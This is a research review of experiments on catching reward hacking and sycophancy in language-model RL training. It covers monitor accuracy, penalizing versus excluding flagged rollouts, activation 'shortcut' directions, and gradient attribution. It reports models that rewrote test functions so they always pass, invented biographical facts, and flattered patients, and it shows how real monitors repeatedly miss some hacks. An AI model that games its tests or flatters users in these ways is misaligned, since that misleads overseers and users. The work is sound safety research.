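Problem difficulty also affected whether the model learned to hack. Before training, the model could solve about 20% of the standard problems. On an easier set, where it could solve 49%, only six of ten runs hacked. Wu and Tang found a similar effect in two other models by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Cheating took over sooner when the limit was lower. The same grader flaw can therefore produce a trait in one environment and not in another, depending on how often honest attempts earn the reward.

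### Excluding a rollout or penalizing it

Suppose a group contains two hacks, one correct solution and one failed attempt, and a monitor flags both hacks. The developer can subtract 3 points from each hack or exclude both from the group. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Rollout | Original reward | No action | Hacks penalized | Hacks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | +0.58 | −0.58 | None |
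| Hack | 3.5 | +0.58 | −0.58 | None |
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Failed attempt | 0.5 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

A penalty trains the model away from the hacks, whereas exclusion only stops the update from reinforcing them and also leaves fewer rollouts to learn from.

In the first results, from December 2025, penalties worked better than exclusion. The researchers trained three seeds for 200 updates each. Without intervention, the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. With ground-truth labels from running the real tests, penalties cut this to about zero and exclusion cut it to 0.9%. With a logistic-regression probe trained on hacks from similar problems, none of the three runs hacked under penalties and one did under exclusion. With an LLM judge, two of three runs hacked under exclusion.

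Exclusion did have one advantage over penalization. With equally accurate monitors, it left the model about 2 percentage points better at the programming task, probably because wrongly penalizing a solution does more damage than wrongly excluding it.

The longer experiments were less favorable to the probe. Wong and colleagues replaced it with one trained on examples of deception from other datasets, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not yet know how the model is cheating. The table shows how well each monitor detected hacks before training began.

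| Monitor | AUROC | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on deception elsewhere | 0.84 | 51% | 10% |
| LLM judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.82 | 67% | 4% |
| Probe trained on hacks in this environment | 0.98 | 92% | About 6% |

In most runs, the model still hacked when the penalty was based on the deception probe or the judge. Compared with before training, the models solved slightly fewer problems with the probe's penalty and slightly more with the judge's. Both groups did worse than models trained without the loophole. The probe trained on hacks from the same environment suppressed hacking on a somewhat easier set of problems, but building it required three runs in which the model had already hacked.

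The researchers also tested artificial monitors that used ground-truth labels with some flipped at random. Monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time matched or beat the real probe and judge, even where the real monitor was more accurate before training. Expected rewards may explain why the 90% version worked. A hack would earn 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average after the 3-point penalty. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time would earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so it had the higher expected reward. A real monitor, by contrast, tends to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly, and those hacks keep their full reward.

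Accuracy on a labeled sample is a poor predictor of how well a monitor will work in training. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each classified about 85% of the sample correctly, but the models trained under their penalties solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively.

Wong and colleagues now recommend excluding the rollouts a probe flags instead of penalizing them, mainly because training against a probe can make it less reliable.

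### Why perfect labels did not always prevent hacking

Exclusion failed in four of ten runs even with ground-truth labels. The labels marked a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Rollouts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the update with a high reward, so the model kept learning to write its own test function. Eventually it did so without solving the problem.

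The same could happen with sycophancy. If a developer excludes only replies that flatter the user and give bad advice, the model can still learn flattery from replies that flatter and give good advice. The developer also has to flag milder or harmless forms of the behavior, which usually means lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Sycophancy in a medical chat environment

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an earlier conference version of this work, added an environment that partly rewards sycophancy. The model answers a patient's question, and the prompt ends with a leading question suggesting a diagnosis that is right half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, which imitates a grader biased toward pleasing the user.

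Wong and colleagues describe sycophancy as suboptimal here because a correct answer always earns more. At first, though, the model could earn far more by always agreeing with the patient than by working out the diagnosis. Always agreeing would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points, while the model's accuracy on the standard training questions started at only about 25%.

Correcting the grader alone might not be enough. Even without the half point, a model that always agreed with the suggestions would earn 0.5 points on average, twice what it would earn from its own diagnoses at its starting accuracy. This is the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues demonstrated. To prevent it, the developer would also have to change how often the suggestions are right.

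Training on sycophancy in medical content apparently also made the unmonitored models somewhat more sycophantic in tone. They wrote phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often and validated patients' worries before answering, although the grader checked only whether the medical content agreed with the reference or the patient's suggestion.

For this environment, the researchers trained a sycophancy probe on responses generated the same way as for a persona vector. The probe was a small network that gives different tokens different weights. In early experiments, logistic-regression probes that averaged over tokens or used only the last one had been too sensitive to response length. A plain direction score also averages over tokens, so it could have the same problem.

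The probe transferred poorly to the medical environment, where its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for a probe trained on examples from that environment. At the lower of the two reported thresholds, the transferred probe flagged 75% of sycophantic responses and 48% of the others. About two in five test responses were sycophantic, so these rates imply that about half of the flagged responses were false positives.

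Using the probe to apply a penalty at the higher threshold did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers then lowered the threshold, excluded flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them, and replaced hard questions with easier ones. Together, these changes cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, to about the level of models trained without the loophole. The rate of correct answers fell by 1.2 points. A stronger LLM judge with a lower threshold and the same easier questions cut sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

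The probe was responsible for only part of the result. When the researchers undid the three changes one at a time, they found that each had contributed, including the easier questions. Excluding an equal share of rollouts at random would help show how much the probe's selection mattered.

A third environment rewarded short biographies for accuracy, quality and detail, with detail weighted double. Models learned to invent facts. By the end of unmonitored training, the average detail score had risen from 0.30 to 0.96 and the share of supported claims had fallen from 23% to 11%. A probe trained on a public hallucination dataset reduced this behavior by only 9 percentage points at best, while the best judge reduced it by 86. The probe caught 68% of the invented biographies in its test set but only about 30% of those written as hacking became common. The biographies a model writes after many updates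 can differ from those in the test set.

The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reported that better monitors cut hacking in these two environments from 70–100% to zero. But the November 2026 paper reports only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully eliminated it without affecting performance.

### A direction built from sentences about shortcuts

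Wu and Tang used an actual activation direction instead of a trained network. They gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B write access to the tests for programming problems and trained them with GRPO for 200 updates. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but at first their own solutions failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 updates, received little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always passed.

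To build a "shortcut" direction, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, a worker scored on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The direction is the difference between the two sentences' activations, averaged over 60 of the pairs. It correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs.

This direction separated hacking rollouts from the others with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The average shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking over training, and it stayed flat when the models had no write access. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed hacking much less closely, so screening with a deception direction would have worked less well.

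Reinforcement learning hardly rotated the direction. Versions extracted before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The direction in *Beyond Fixed Directions* rotated a great deal, and the difference could come from the concept, the model or the length of the run.

The researchers then used the shortcut score to change the rewards before GRPO computed the advantages from them. For each rollout, z is the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds its group's average. Only rollouts with a positive z lose reward. One version subtracts α × z from the reward. The other multiplies the reward by 1 − α × S(z), where S is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1.

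The strength α greatly affects how much a hack earns after adjustment. An honest failure that compiles earns 0.5 points in this environment, and a successful hack earns 3.5. The table shows what a hack with z = 1 would earn after each adjustment.

| Version | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Multiply | 0.94 | −1.62 |

Only the multiplying version with α = 2 makes this hack less rewarding than an honest failure. The results for Phi-4-mini fit this pattern. With the multiplying version, the hack rate after training was 84% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. The researchers used α = 2 for the main comparison:

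| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| LLM-judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Direction score, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Direction score, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

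The researchers measured hacking when the models had write access to the tests and problem solving when they did not, so cheating could not raise the problem-solving score. The multiplying version likewise cut hacking in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, from 75–79% to 16–18%.

The direction did better than the judge with one version of the penalty and worse with the other. Both versions used the same scores, so the penalty formula mattered at least as much as the detector. The comparison also lacks ranges across seeds, which is a concern because results vary so much between such runs.

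As printed, the multiplying formula at α = 2 would take away the whole reward from a correct and honest rollout that scores even slightly above its group's average. In training without write access, though, the penalized models solved almost as many problems as the others, so the harm may be small in practice. The method also compares scores only within a group, so if every rollout in a group cheats, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. It is therefore better at stopping cheating early than at reversing it once most rollouts cheat.

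### When reading the output is enough

A script could have detected the hacks in both coding benchmarks by checking whether the model defined a test function and whether its solution passed the real tests. This made the benchmarks easy to label, but they provide little evidence about whether activations can reveal something the text does not.

In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on arithmetic problems with a grader that had a planted bug. The grader also accepted a particular wrong number, and each prompt contained that number as a hint. Within about five updates, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint identified them perfectly, and using only the size of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.98. Just before the model began its answer,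 the probe was barely better than chance.

When the grader also required written steps, the hack did not return. A disguised hack, with plausible steps leading to the wrong number, would have been harder to spot, but the model almost never produced one, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. The test used one small model, a toy task and a single seed.

Sycophancy is a fairer test because no script can identify it reliably. Before training, neither the persona-style probe nor the judge identified it well in the medical environment, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69. The probe was no more accurate there, but it would probably take less compute than the judge, a 235-billion-parameter model.

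### Gradient attribution with a planted trigger

Nautiyal tested whether a method can find, after training, the rollouts that taught a model a behavior. As in Nautiyal's retraining test, which used a closely matched setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce a nonsense word in response to a trigger. In the main runs, rollouts could earn the bonus only during the first 200 of 1,000 updates, and only if they were in a randomly chosen half. The method should therefore identify the rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of the total.

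Nautiyal's evaluation software, BehaviorTrace, tested how well several gradient methods could find these rollouts. Each method flagged the same number of rollouts as had received the bonus, so the figures below are label precision.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gradient method with a behavior target | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
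| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Ranking by the length of the gradient, with no information about the behavior (second row), reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds, so the gradient methods are less successful than they first appear.

This happens because, in GRPO, groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient and the rest contribute updates of roughly comparable scale. The size of the total gradient therefore depends largely on how many groups had unequal rewards. The bonus made rewards unequal within groups because only some rollouts received it. Large gradients thus marked the updates in which the bonus was active, but did not show which rollouts had received it.

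These methods also used one combined gradient for each update, so all the rollouts in an update had the same score. Within the early updates that had a nonzero gradient, every method was close to chance, and a better attribution formula could not have fixed this.

### Fluency and verdicts that changed between runs

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The original text could not be recovered because the training logs had stored only hashes of it, so the study used new rollouts from the checkpoint saved after 100 updates. For each group, Nautiyal tested whether rollouts with the planted word scored higher than those without it.

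By that point, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model, and almost any measure of how typical a response was could pass the test. On seed 2, the model's average log-probability per token, which Nautiyal calls fluency, had an AUROC of 0.72. Gradient size also had 0.72, and the two measures of gradient similarity to the behavior had 0.67 and 0.65. On all three checkpoints, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same responses.

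The same problem could affect direction scores late in a run. Once a model flatters the user in nine replies out of ten, flattering replies are typical, so a score that only measures how typical a reply is would seem to detect flattery. A developer can check for this by ranking the same rollouts by log-probability.

Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict within a group. The table shows the AUROC of what remained.

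| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Nautiyal decided in advance that similarity would count as successful only if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size. Similarity did not meet this standard on any seed. It came closest on seed 1, but its confidence interval was slightly wider than the limit set beforehand.

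Generating new responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint then lowered the similarity score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is consistent with chance. The confidence interval for the first sample, 0.55 to 0.70, reflected variation within that sample, so it did not show how much the score could change with new responses. One run with one set of responses could have supported either the conclusion that the score was better than chance or the conclusion that it was not, so a developer should repeat both the run and the sampling before trusting a gradient ranking.

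### A clearer signal in individual tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient for the planted word alone, rather than for the whole response, and compared it with two targets. The in-context target came from places where the word occurred in the model's actual responses, and the constructed target came from text with the word placed at the start of a reply.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
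|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.30 |
| Constructed | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

These are cosine similarities. The in-context target always matched the planted word's gradient to some degree, while the constructed target never did, and its similarity was slightly negative on seed 2. A developer who used an artificial example of sycophancy as the target could therefore get a misleading ranking even if the rest of the calculation were correct. Real sycophantic replies from the trained model would be a safer choice.

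The planted word makes up only a few tokens of a long response, so its effect can be hard to detect in the gradient of the whole response, much as a short passage can be hard to detect in averaged activations. Scoring individual passages might help with both methods, but a trait such as sycophancy is usually spread over many ordinary words. The token result also depends partly on this model's use of the same parameters to encode a word as input and to predict it as output.

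To save space, an earlier version of the software kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. Those entries covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens, which did not include the trigger, so the scores contained no information about the behavior. The later version compresses the whole gradient.

BehaviorTrace tested one small model and one planted word, which a simple text search could also have found. It tested only one gradient method, with variations, on individual rollouts. Because it did not test direction scores, its negative results do not show that a direction would have done better. Its controls would be useful for comparing the two methods, but direction scores would need a different control in place of gradient size, such as the unrelated directions that Wu and Tang used.

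### Ranking environments and checking the ranking

None of these studies tested the procedure that the developer with forty environments would follow. Wong and colleagues trained on each environment separately, so they knew which one had produced the trait. Wu and Tang used a single environment, and Nautiyal looked within one environment for the rollouts responsible for the trait. Literature searches found no study that ranks several reinforcement learning environments by a trait direction and then retrains the model to check the ranking.

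The closest study is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which tests whether a model's scores on seven safety benchmarks predict how misaligned it will become when trained in several environments. Most of the benchmarks predicted this poorly. A sycophancy benchmark had the strongest correlation, but it was useful only where the exploit depended on guessing what the user wanted, such as by matching the user's political views. The scores measure the model's behavior before training rather than what it learned from its rollouts. Still, the results suggest that we should not expect a sycophancy measure to predict misalignment from unrelated exploits.

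Researchers could run the missing test with the three environments that Wong and colleagues released, each of which comes with and without its loophole. They would train one model on a mixture of all three with the loopholes open and rank the environments by their advantage-weighted sycophancy scores. The medical environment should rank highest. They would then retrain twice, once with only the medical loophole closed and once with only the coding loophole closed. If the ranking is right, closing the medical loophole should reduce sycophancy much more than closing the coding loophole.

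Each of the original runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours on H200s. If runs on the mixture took about as long, ten seeds for each of the three conditions would need 240 to 360 GPU-hours. However, the three environments have such different tasks that ranking them would be an easy test. A harder test would add versions of the medical environment in which the leading questions are right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, to see whether the scores can also rank environments that look almost the same.

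## Errors from a misidentified direction or a wrong gradient target

The accuracy of an environment ranking depends on how well the direction tracks the unwanted trait. A direction that researchers label "sycophancy" may instead track something that accompanies sycophancy, or it may cover one sycophantic habit and miss another. It can also stop matching the trait as training changes the model. Gradient attribution has a similar weakness because its results depend on which response or activation the developer chooses to explain.

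### Directions that track a correlate

For OLMo 3, the dataset that scored highest on Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction was a set of school mathematics problems about invented people. In a typical example, a farmer doubts a news report about the weight of beef cows and decides to weigh his own herd. The response explains how to calculate the change and doesn't flatter anyone. Yet the dataset's mean score was +0.168, about four times that of WildChat (+0.041), a collection of real chatbot conversations where one would expect more sycophancy.

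The researchers noticed that the highest-scoring datasets often describe named people and use positive words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones are drier. SmolLM3's top dataset consists of summaries. A typical one describes a man named Michael who is pleased with a project and agrees to regular meetings. The agreement in this text is between two colleagues, not between a model and its user.

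The names can't have contributed to the direction directly, because both completions in each contrast pair follow the same biography. The direction may represent something broader, such as whether an answer fits the person in the prompt, which a word problem about a farmer could also activate. This explanation is only a guess, but the correlate affects one of the study's main findings, that the four top-ranked datasets for OLMo 3 are all SFT datasets. Two of them consist of mathematics problems and one of Python exercises. The fourth, FLAN, contains many one- or two-word answers, which get extreme scores regardless of their content.

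Writing style can also affect scores more than content does. The researchers used OLMo 3 to score pairs of human-written Reddit replies in which readers had clearly preferred one reply to the other. The preferred replies averaged −0.155 and the others −0.165, while the SFT data averaged +0.052. The gap between the Reddit replies and the SFT data was therefore about twenty times the gap between preferred and less preferred replies. The researchers attribute part of the Reddit replies' low scores to the style of human writing, so a developer shouldn't use such scores to compare human-written documents with rollouts.

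Swapping the answer options can show how much of a direction's effect comes from a correlate. On 200 of the 300 multiple-choice items in the steering check, option A was "Agree" and option B was "Disagree". Steering SmolLM3 toward sycophancy raised the log-odds of A over B by 3.5 on average. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the same steering lowered the log-odds by 1.4. The change would have stayed at +3.5 if steering affected only the preference for the letter A, and become −3.5 if it affected only the preference for the option's wording. Treating the effect as the sum of the two preferences gives about 1.1 for the letter and 2.5 for the wording. Steering only the prompt produced nearly all of the effect, while steering only the model's answer produced almost none.

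### One name for several traits

No single score for "sycophancy" could have predicted how preference training changed OLMo 3, because the training increased one kind of social sycophancy and reduced another. Yang and colleagues gave the model posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, the share of replies that validated the writer's feelings rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, but the share that accepted the writer's framing of the situation fell from 87.7% to 70.5%.

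A direction can also represent a different kind of sycophancy from the one its makers intended. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure degrees of sycophancy, not just its presence. They had a model answer questions from the same collection of biographies and opinions that Yang and colleagues used, then rewrite each answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, which gave seven levels. The researchers kept the sparse-autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B whose average activation never fell from one level to the next as the answers moved away from neutral in either direction.

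An LLM judge rated 175 of the answers from 0 to 4 on seven attributes to help identify what these features tracked. For five of the attributes, the table shows the average ratings at three levels and the strength of the attribute's rank correlation with the features' total activation.

| Attribute | Least sycophantic level | Neutral level | Most sycophantic level | Correlation with chosen features | Correlation with random features |
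|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.12 | 2.48 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct the user | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The features follow flattery and cheerfulness but not agreement with the user's beliefs. The ratings suggest this is because the model made answers more sycophantic by adding praise, eventually addressing users as supreme beings, while conforming to their beliefs less than it did in the neutral answer. The last row is not very informative because the answers almost always corrected the user at every level.

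Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features track sycophancy and not surface confounds, but they count positive sentiment as part of sycophancy. A developer might not, since an honest reply can also be cheerful. The researchers' probe stayed at least 98% accurate on three new subjects, while the accuracy of a probe without the graded selection fell from 98.3% to between 90.0% and 96.7%. These results show that the features carry over to new topics, but not that they carry over from flattery to agreement, because the researchers generated the new test answers by the same kind of rewriting.

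Two groups started from the same opinion questions but got different "sycophancy" directions. One direction separated answers that matched the user's opinion from answers that didn't, and the other mostly separated praise from its absence. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise have separate directions. The developer whose model praises weak drafts would probably do better with the second direction, but would need the first to investigate dropped answers.

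### Two accounts of when OLMo 3 became sycophantic

The same ambiguity helps explain an apparent contradiction about OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that its sycophancy was mostly in place after SFT, while Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled it. Both measured how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, but they applied the pressure differently.

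| | Yang and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematics and medical questions with free-form answers | Multiple-choice general knowledge |
| Answers tested | Those each checkpoint got right | 1,000 that every model got right |
| User's challenge | Always names a wrong answer, sometimes with a fake citation | Expresses doubt without naming another answer |
| Timing | Half before the model answers, half after | Always after |
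| Rate after SFT | 60.5% | 12% |
| Rate after preference training | 63.8% | 32% |

The first test's higher starting point can't explain the gap. Going from 12% to 32% is an increase of about 1.2 in log-odds, and the same increase would have taken the first test from 60.5% to about 84%.

The wording of the challenge is a more likely explanation. All the models that Blank and colleagues tested gave in more often when the user named a wrong answer. Preference training may mainly have made OLMo 3 give in when the user only expressed doubt, a challenge the other test never used. The effect of preference training also varied by subject. In Yang and colleagues' test, it raised the rate on mathematics from 46.9% to 53.5% but lowered it on medical questions from 86.7% to 82.2%.

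The two studies' measurements therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Both groups found that preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and made Tülu 3 less likely to. But no general claim about how much sycophancy SFT accounts for holds across both studies. In all nine of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the model after SFT had at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after preference training. On Blank and colleagues' test, the figure for OLMo 3 would be 38%.

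The two accounts also overlap on where the trait may have come from. Yang and colleagues note that other models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a large part of the SFT data. Some of the apparent effect of SFT could therefore have come from those models' preference training.

Comparing the two studies also tests the direction against retraining results. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the delta-learning pairs alone, it became more sycophantic than after training on all the preference data. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. The chosen responses in these two groups had mean scores of +0.069 and +0.061 on Yang and colleagues' direction, with overlapping confidence intervals. The direction ranked the two groups correctly but barely separated them, despite their very different effects. This may be because the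 direction came from opinion questions, or because scoring only the chosen response ignores the rejected one, which also affects preference training.

### Directions that go out of date

Even a well-chosen direction can give different rankings at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues ranked each model's datasets with the base checkpoint and again with the final checkpoint, each time using that checkpoint's own direction. The rank correlation was 0.91 for OLMo 3 and 0.66 for SmolLM3, but only 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is indistinguishable from zero with 29 datasets. A difference in layer can't explain the Tülu 3 result, because both rankings used layer 12.

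Their broad conclusions about the stages of training held with both checkpoints, but a developer looking for particular datasets in Tülu 3 would have gotten two quite different lists. Both the direction and the way the model processes the text changed with the checkpoint, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference. It also doesn't show which list was better.

A direction can also stay the same while training changes how the model responds to a behavior. One researcher gave a fixed set of cheating transcripts to coding models that had learned to overwrite their tests in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The deception probe scored these transcripts lower after training than before, even in runs that did not train with the probe. On a 20-question quiz, the models also endorsed overriding an evaluation 10 times instead of 6, and 14 times in runs that penalized rollouts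 the probe flagged.

The researcher proposes that training on successful cheating makes a model stop treating it as deceptive. Supervised fine-tuning on the cheating rollouts shifted the original model's probe scores about as much as reinforcement learning had, which supports this. The experiments were quick and covered one environment. If the same happens with sycophancy, a model could learn to treat praise as ordinary good manners, and its rollouts could score lower late in training even though it flatters users no less than before. Running all the rollouts through the starting checkpoint would avoid this problem, though the checkpoint's direction may still differ from the final model's.

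### A placebo direction that worked as well as the real one

A researcher using a modified version of Wong and colleagues' coding environment built a direction from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. The researcher used it to route updates from rollouts with suspected cheating into a separate adapter, then removed that adapter after training to try to remove the cheating. For comparison, the researcher repeated the run with a direction that contrasted vampires with werewolves and with a random direction.

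| Direction used to sort the rollouts | Cheating after removing the adapter |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| None (ordinary training) | 32.3% |

Without the placebo, this would have looked like strong evidence for the cheating direction. The researcher traced the result to a shortcut in the setup. For the first 30 updates, each batch of about 32 rollouts included four cheating solutions from another model to speed up training. The model in training wrote the rest. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the rollouts by which model wrote them, and that was enough to catch most of the cheating.

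The random direction did worse, but it still removed about 70% of the cheating. It was also an imperfect control because, unlike the two meaningful directions, it did not lie in the part of activation space that the adapter could use. The comparison used only 32 test prompts, so 9.4% corresponds to three answers.

The researcher then collected rollouts from a run without the shortcut, in which one model had written both the cheating and the honest solutions. The table shows how well each direction identified the cheating, using an F-score that weights precision more heavily than recall. A perfect classifier would score 1.

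| Source of the direction | Read from activations | Read from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| True labels of cheating rollouts | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Without the authorship clue, the relevant directions did at best slightly better than the placebo, and one did worse. Using gradients didn't solve the problem. However, Wu and Tang's "shortcut" direction did detect cheating in a similar environment.

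To validate a direction, a developer has to show both that using it reduces the trait and that the same intervention fails, or works much less well, with an unrelated direction built in the same way. Otherwise the effect may come from the setup rather than the direction.

Steering checks also need a comparison with random directions. At layer 15 of OLMo 3, subtracting Yang and colleagues' direction lowered the judge's sycophancy score by 7.2 points. Three random directions, each subtracted at the same strength, lowered it by an average of 3.6 points, but one of them lowered it by 6.2. A developer who had tried only that random direction would have seen a difference of just 1 point.

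In ordinary GRPO, the model being trained writes every rollout in a group, so the rollouts don't differ in authorship. The problem could return if a developer mixes in demonstrations from another model, reuses old rollouts, or compares environments in which different models supply part of the text.

### When the gradient target is wrong

An influence function has no trait direction to get wrong, but it needs a target. If the target is a whole response, the gradient is a sum over all its tokens:

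∇ log p(response) = ∇ log p(token 1) + ∇ log p(token 2) + …

This sum doesn't distinguish the tokens that express the trait from the rest. That is probably why, for Kowal and colleagues' question about revenge, the influence function ranked legal terms and tax relief highly, while Concept Influence ranked criminality and historical oppression highly.

Influence function scores measure an effect on the loss on a response, while Concept Influence scores measure an effect on a projection. The two have different units, so it means little that the researchers report a score for the top topic under Concept Influence nearly 2,000 times that of the top topic under the influence function. Retraining is a better test, and there, removing whole topics in order of Concept Influence changed the "evil" trait more than removing them in order of ordinary influence. But the largest differences came after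 removing 25% to 80% of the data, and Concept Influence was more precise at identifying flawed examples mainly after the first half had been removed. A developer who wants to remove a few percent of the data can't assume the same advantage.

Aiming at more than one response does not necessarily help. In the same researchers' experiments on individual examples, using the five most "evil" answers as the target gave about the same results as using only the first. A more promising remedy is to subtract a comparison response:

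target = log p(flattering reply) − log p(honest reply)

If both replies discuss the same short story, subtracting one gradient from the other largely cancels the parts that concern plots and publishers. But as with the subtraction that produces a trait direction, other differences between the replies remain. If the flattering reply is also longer and more excited, the target includes length and excitement.

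Context and gradient size can mislead a gradient method as well, as Nautiyal's artificial target and gradient-size control showed.

### Which errors the methods share

Concept Influence avoids the problem of irrelevant words, but only by depending on a trait direction. Suppose the developer's direction v is a mixture of true sycophancy, s, and a cheerful tone, c, where s and c are perpendicular unit vectors:

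v = 0.6s + 0.8c

Both the direction score and Concept Influence are linear in v. For any training example z,

Concept Influence(z, v) = 0.6 × Concept Influence(z, s) + 0.8 × Concept Influence(z, c)

With weights of 0.6 on sycophancy and 0.8 on cheerfulness, a rollout that would raise the projection on sycophancy by 2 and leave cheerfulness unchanged scores 1.2. One that would raise only cheerfulness by 2 scores 1.6 and ranks higher. Correcting for curvature makes the two estimated effects more accurate, but it can't change the weights.

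| Source of error | Direction score | Influence function aimed at a response | Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction includes a correlate | Yes | No | Yes |
| The target response includes irrelevant words | No | Yes | Less |
| The test prompts come from the wrong context | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score ignores how training carries over between contexts | Yes | No | No |
| Large gradients rank high whatever their content | No | Yes | Yes |
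| The examples show the wrong kind of sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has changed since the developer built the direction or target | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Concept Influence is less exposed to irrelevant words because the test input affects it only through the Jacobian.

Measuring the wrong kind of sycophancy is the hardest of these errors to notice, because it can make all three methods agree. Suppose an LLM judge scores warmth as flattery. If the developer uses that judge to choose both the responses for the direction and the target responses for the influence function, both methods will rank warm environments highest. They would agree because they share a judge, so their agreement would not confirm that these environments encourage sycophancy.

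Agreement between Concept Influence and a direction score is even weaker evidence, because both use the same direction v. To look for a fault in the direction, the developer should compare the direction score with an influence function that targets real responses chosen separately from those used to build the direction.

### Checks in order of cost

The quickest check is to score the same rollouts on other directions. If the developer has saved each rollout's average activation, a new direction needs only one dot product per rollout, which takes seconds even for half a million rollouts. Random directions show how much variation to expect, but placebo directions, built with the same procedure from unrelated contrasts, are a stricter test. The developer can build 19 placebos from contrasts such as formal and casual writing or vampires and werewolves. If the writing environment scores further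 above the other environments on the sycophancy direction than on any placebo, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 20. Placebos that resemble flattery, such as enthusiasm, should also score high, and these help to identify a correlate.

Length and style are also possible confounds. Bohacek and colleagues measured length, hedging, politeness, positive sentiment and exclamation marks at every level of sycophancy. Length was not a simple confound, because the neutral answers were the longest, at about 454 tokens, compared with 351 and 370 at the extremes. Sentiment was a greater concern because its score roughly doubled from the least to the most sycophantic level. A developer can use such measures to predict the trait score within each GRPO group, subtract the prediction, and check whether the environments still rank in the same order. But praise is positive, so subtracting everything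 that sentiment predicts may also remove some of the flattery.

A small set of rewritten replies avoids this problem. For each of 100 drafts, a model could write a warm honest reply, a cold honest one, a warm flattering one and a cold flattering one. A good direction should separate flattering from honest replies at both levels of warmth.

A second extraction set requires a few hundred more responses and judge calls. It should use a different format and, if possible, a different judge. The developer should compare how the two directions rank the environments instead of relying on the cosine between them, because a small difference in direction can change the ranking when environments have similar scores.

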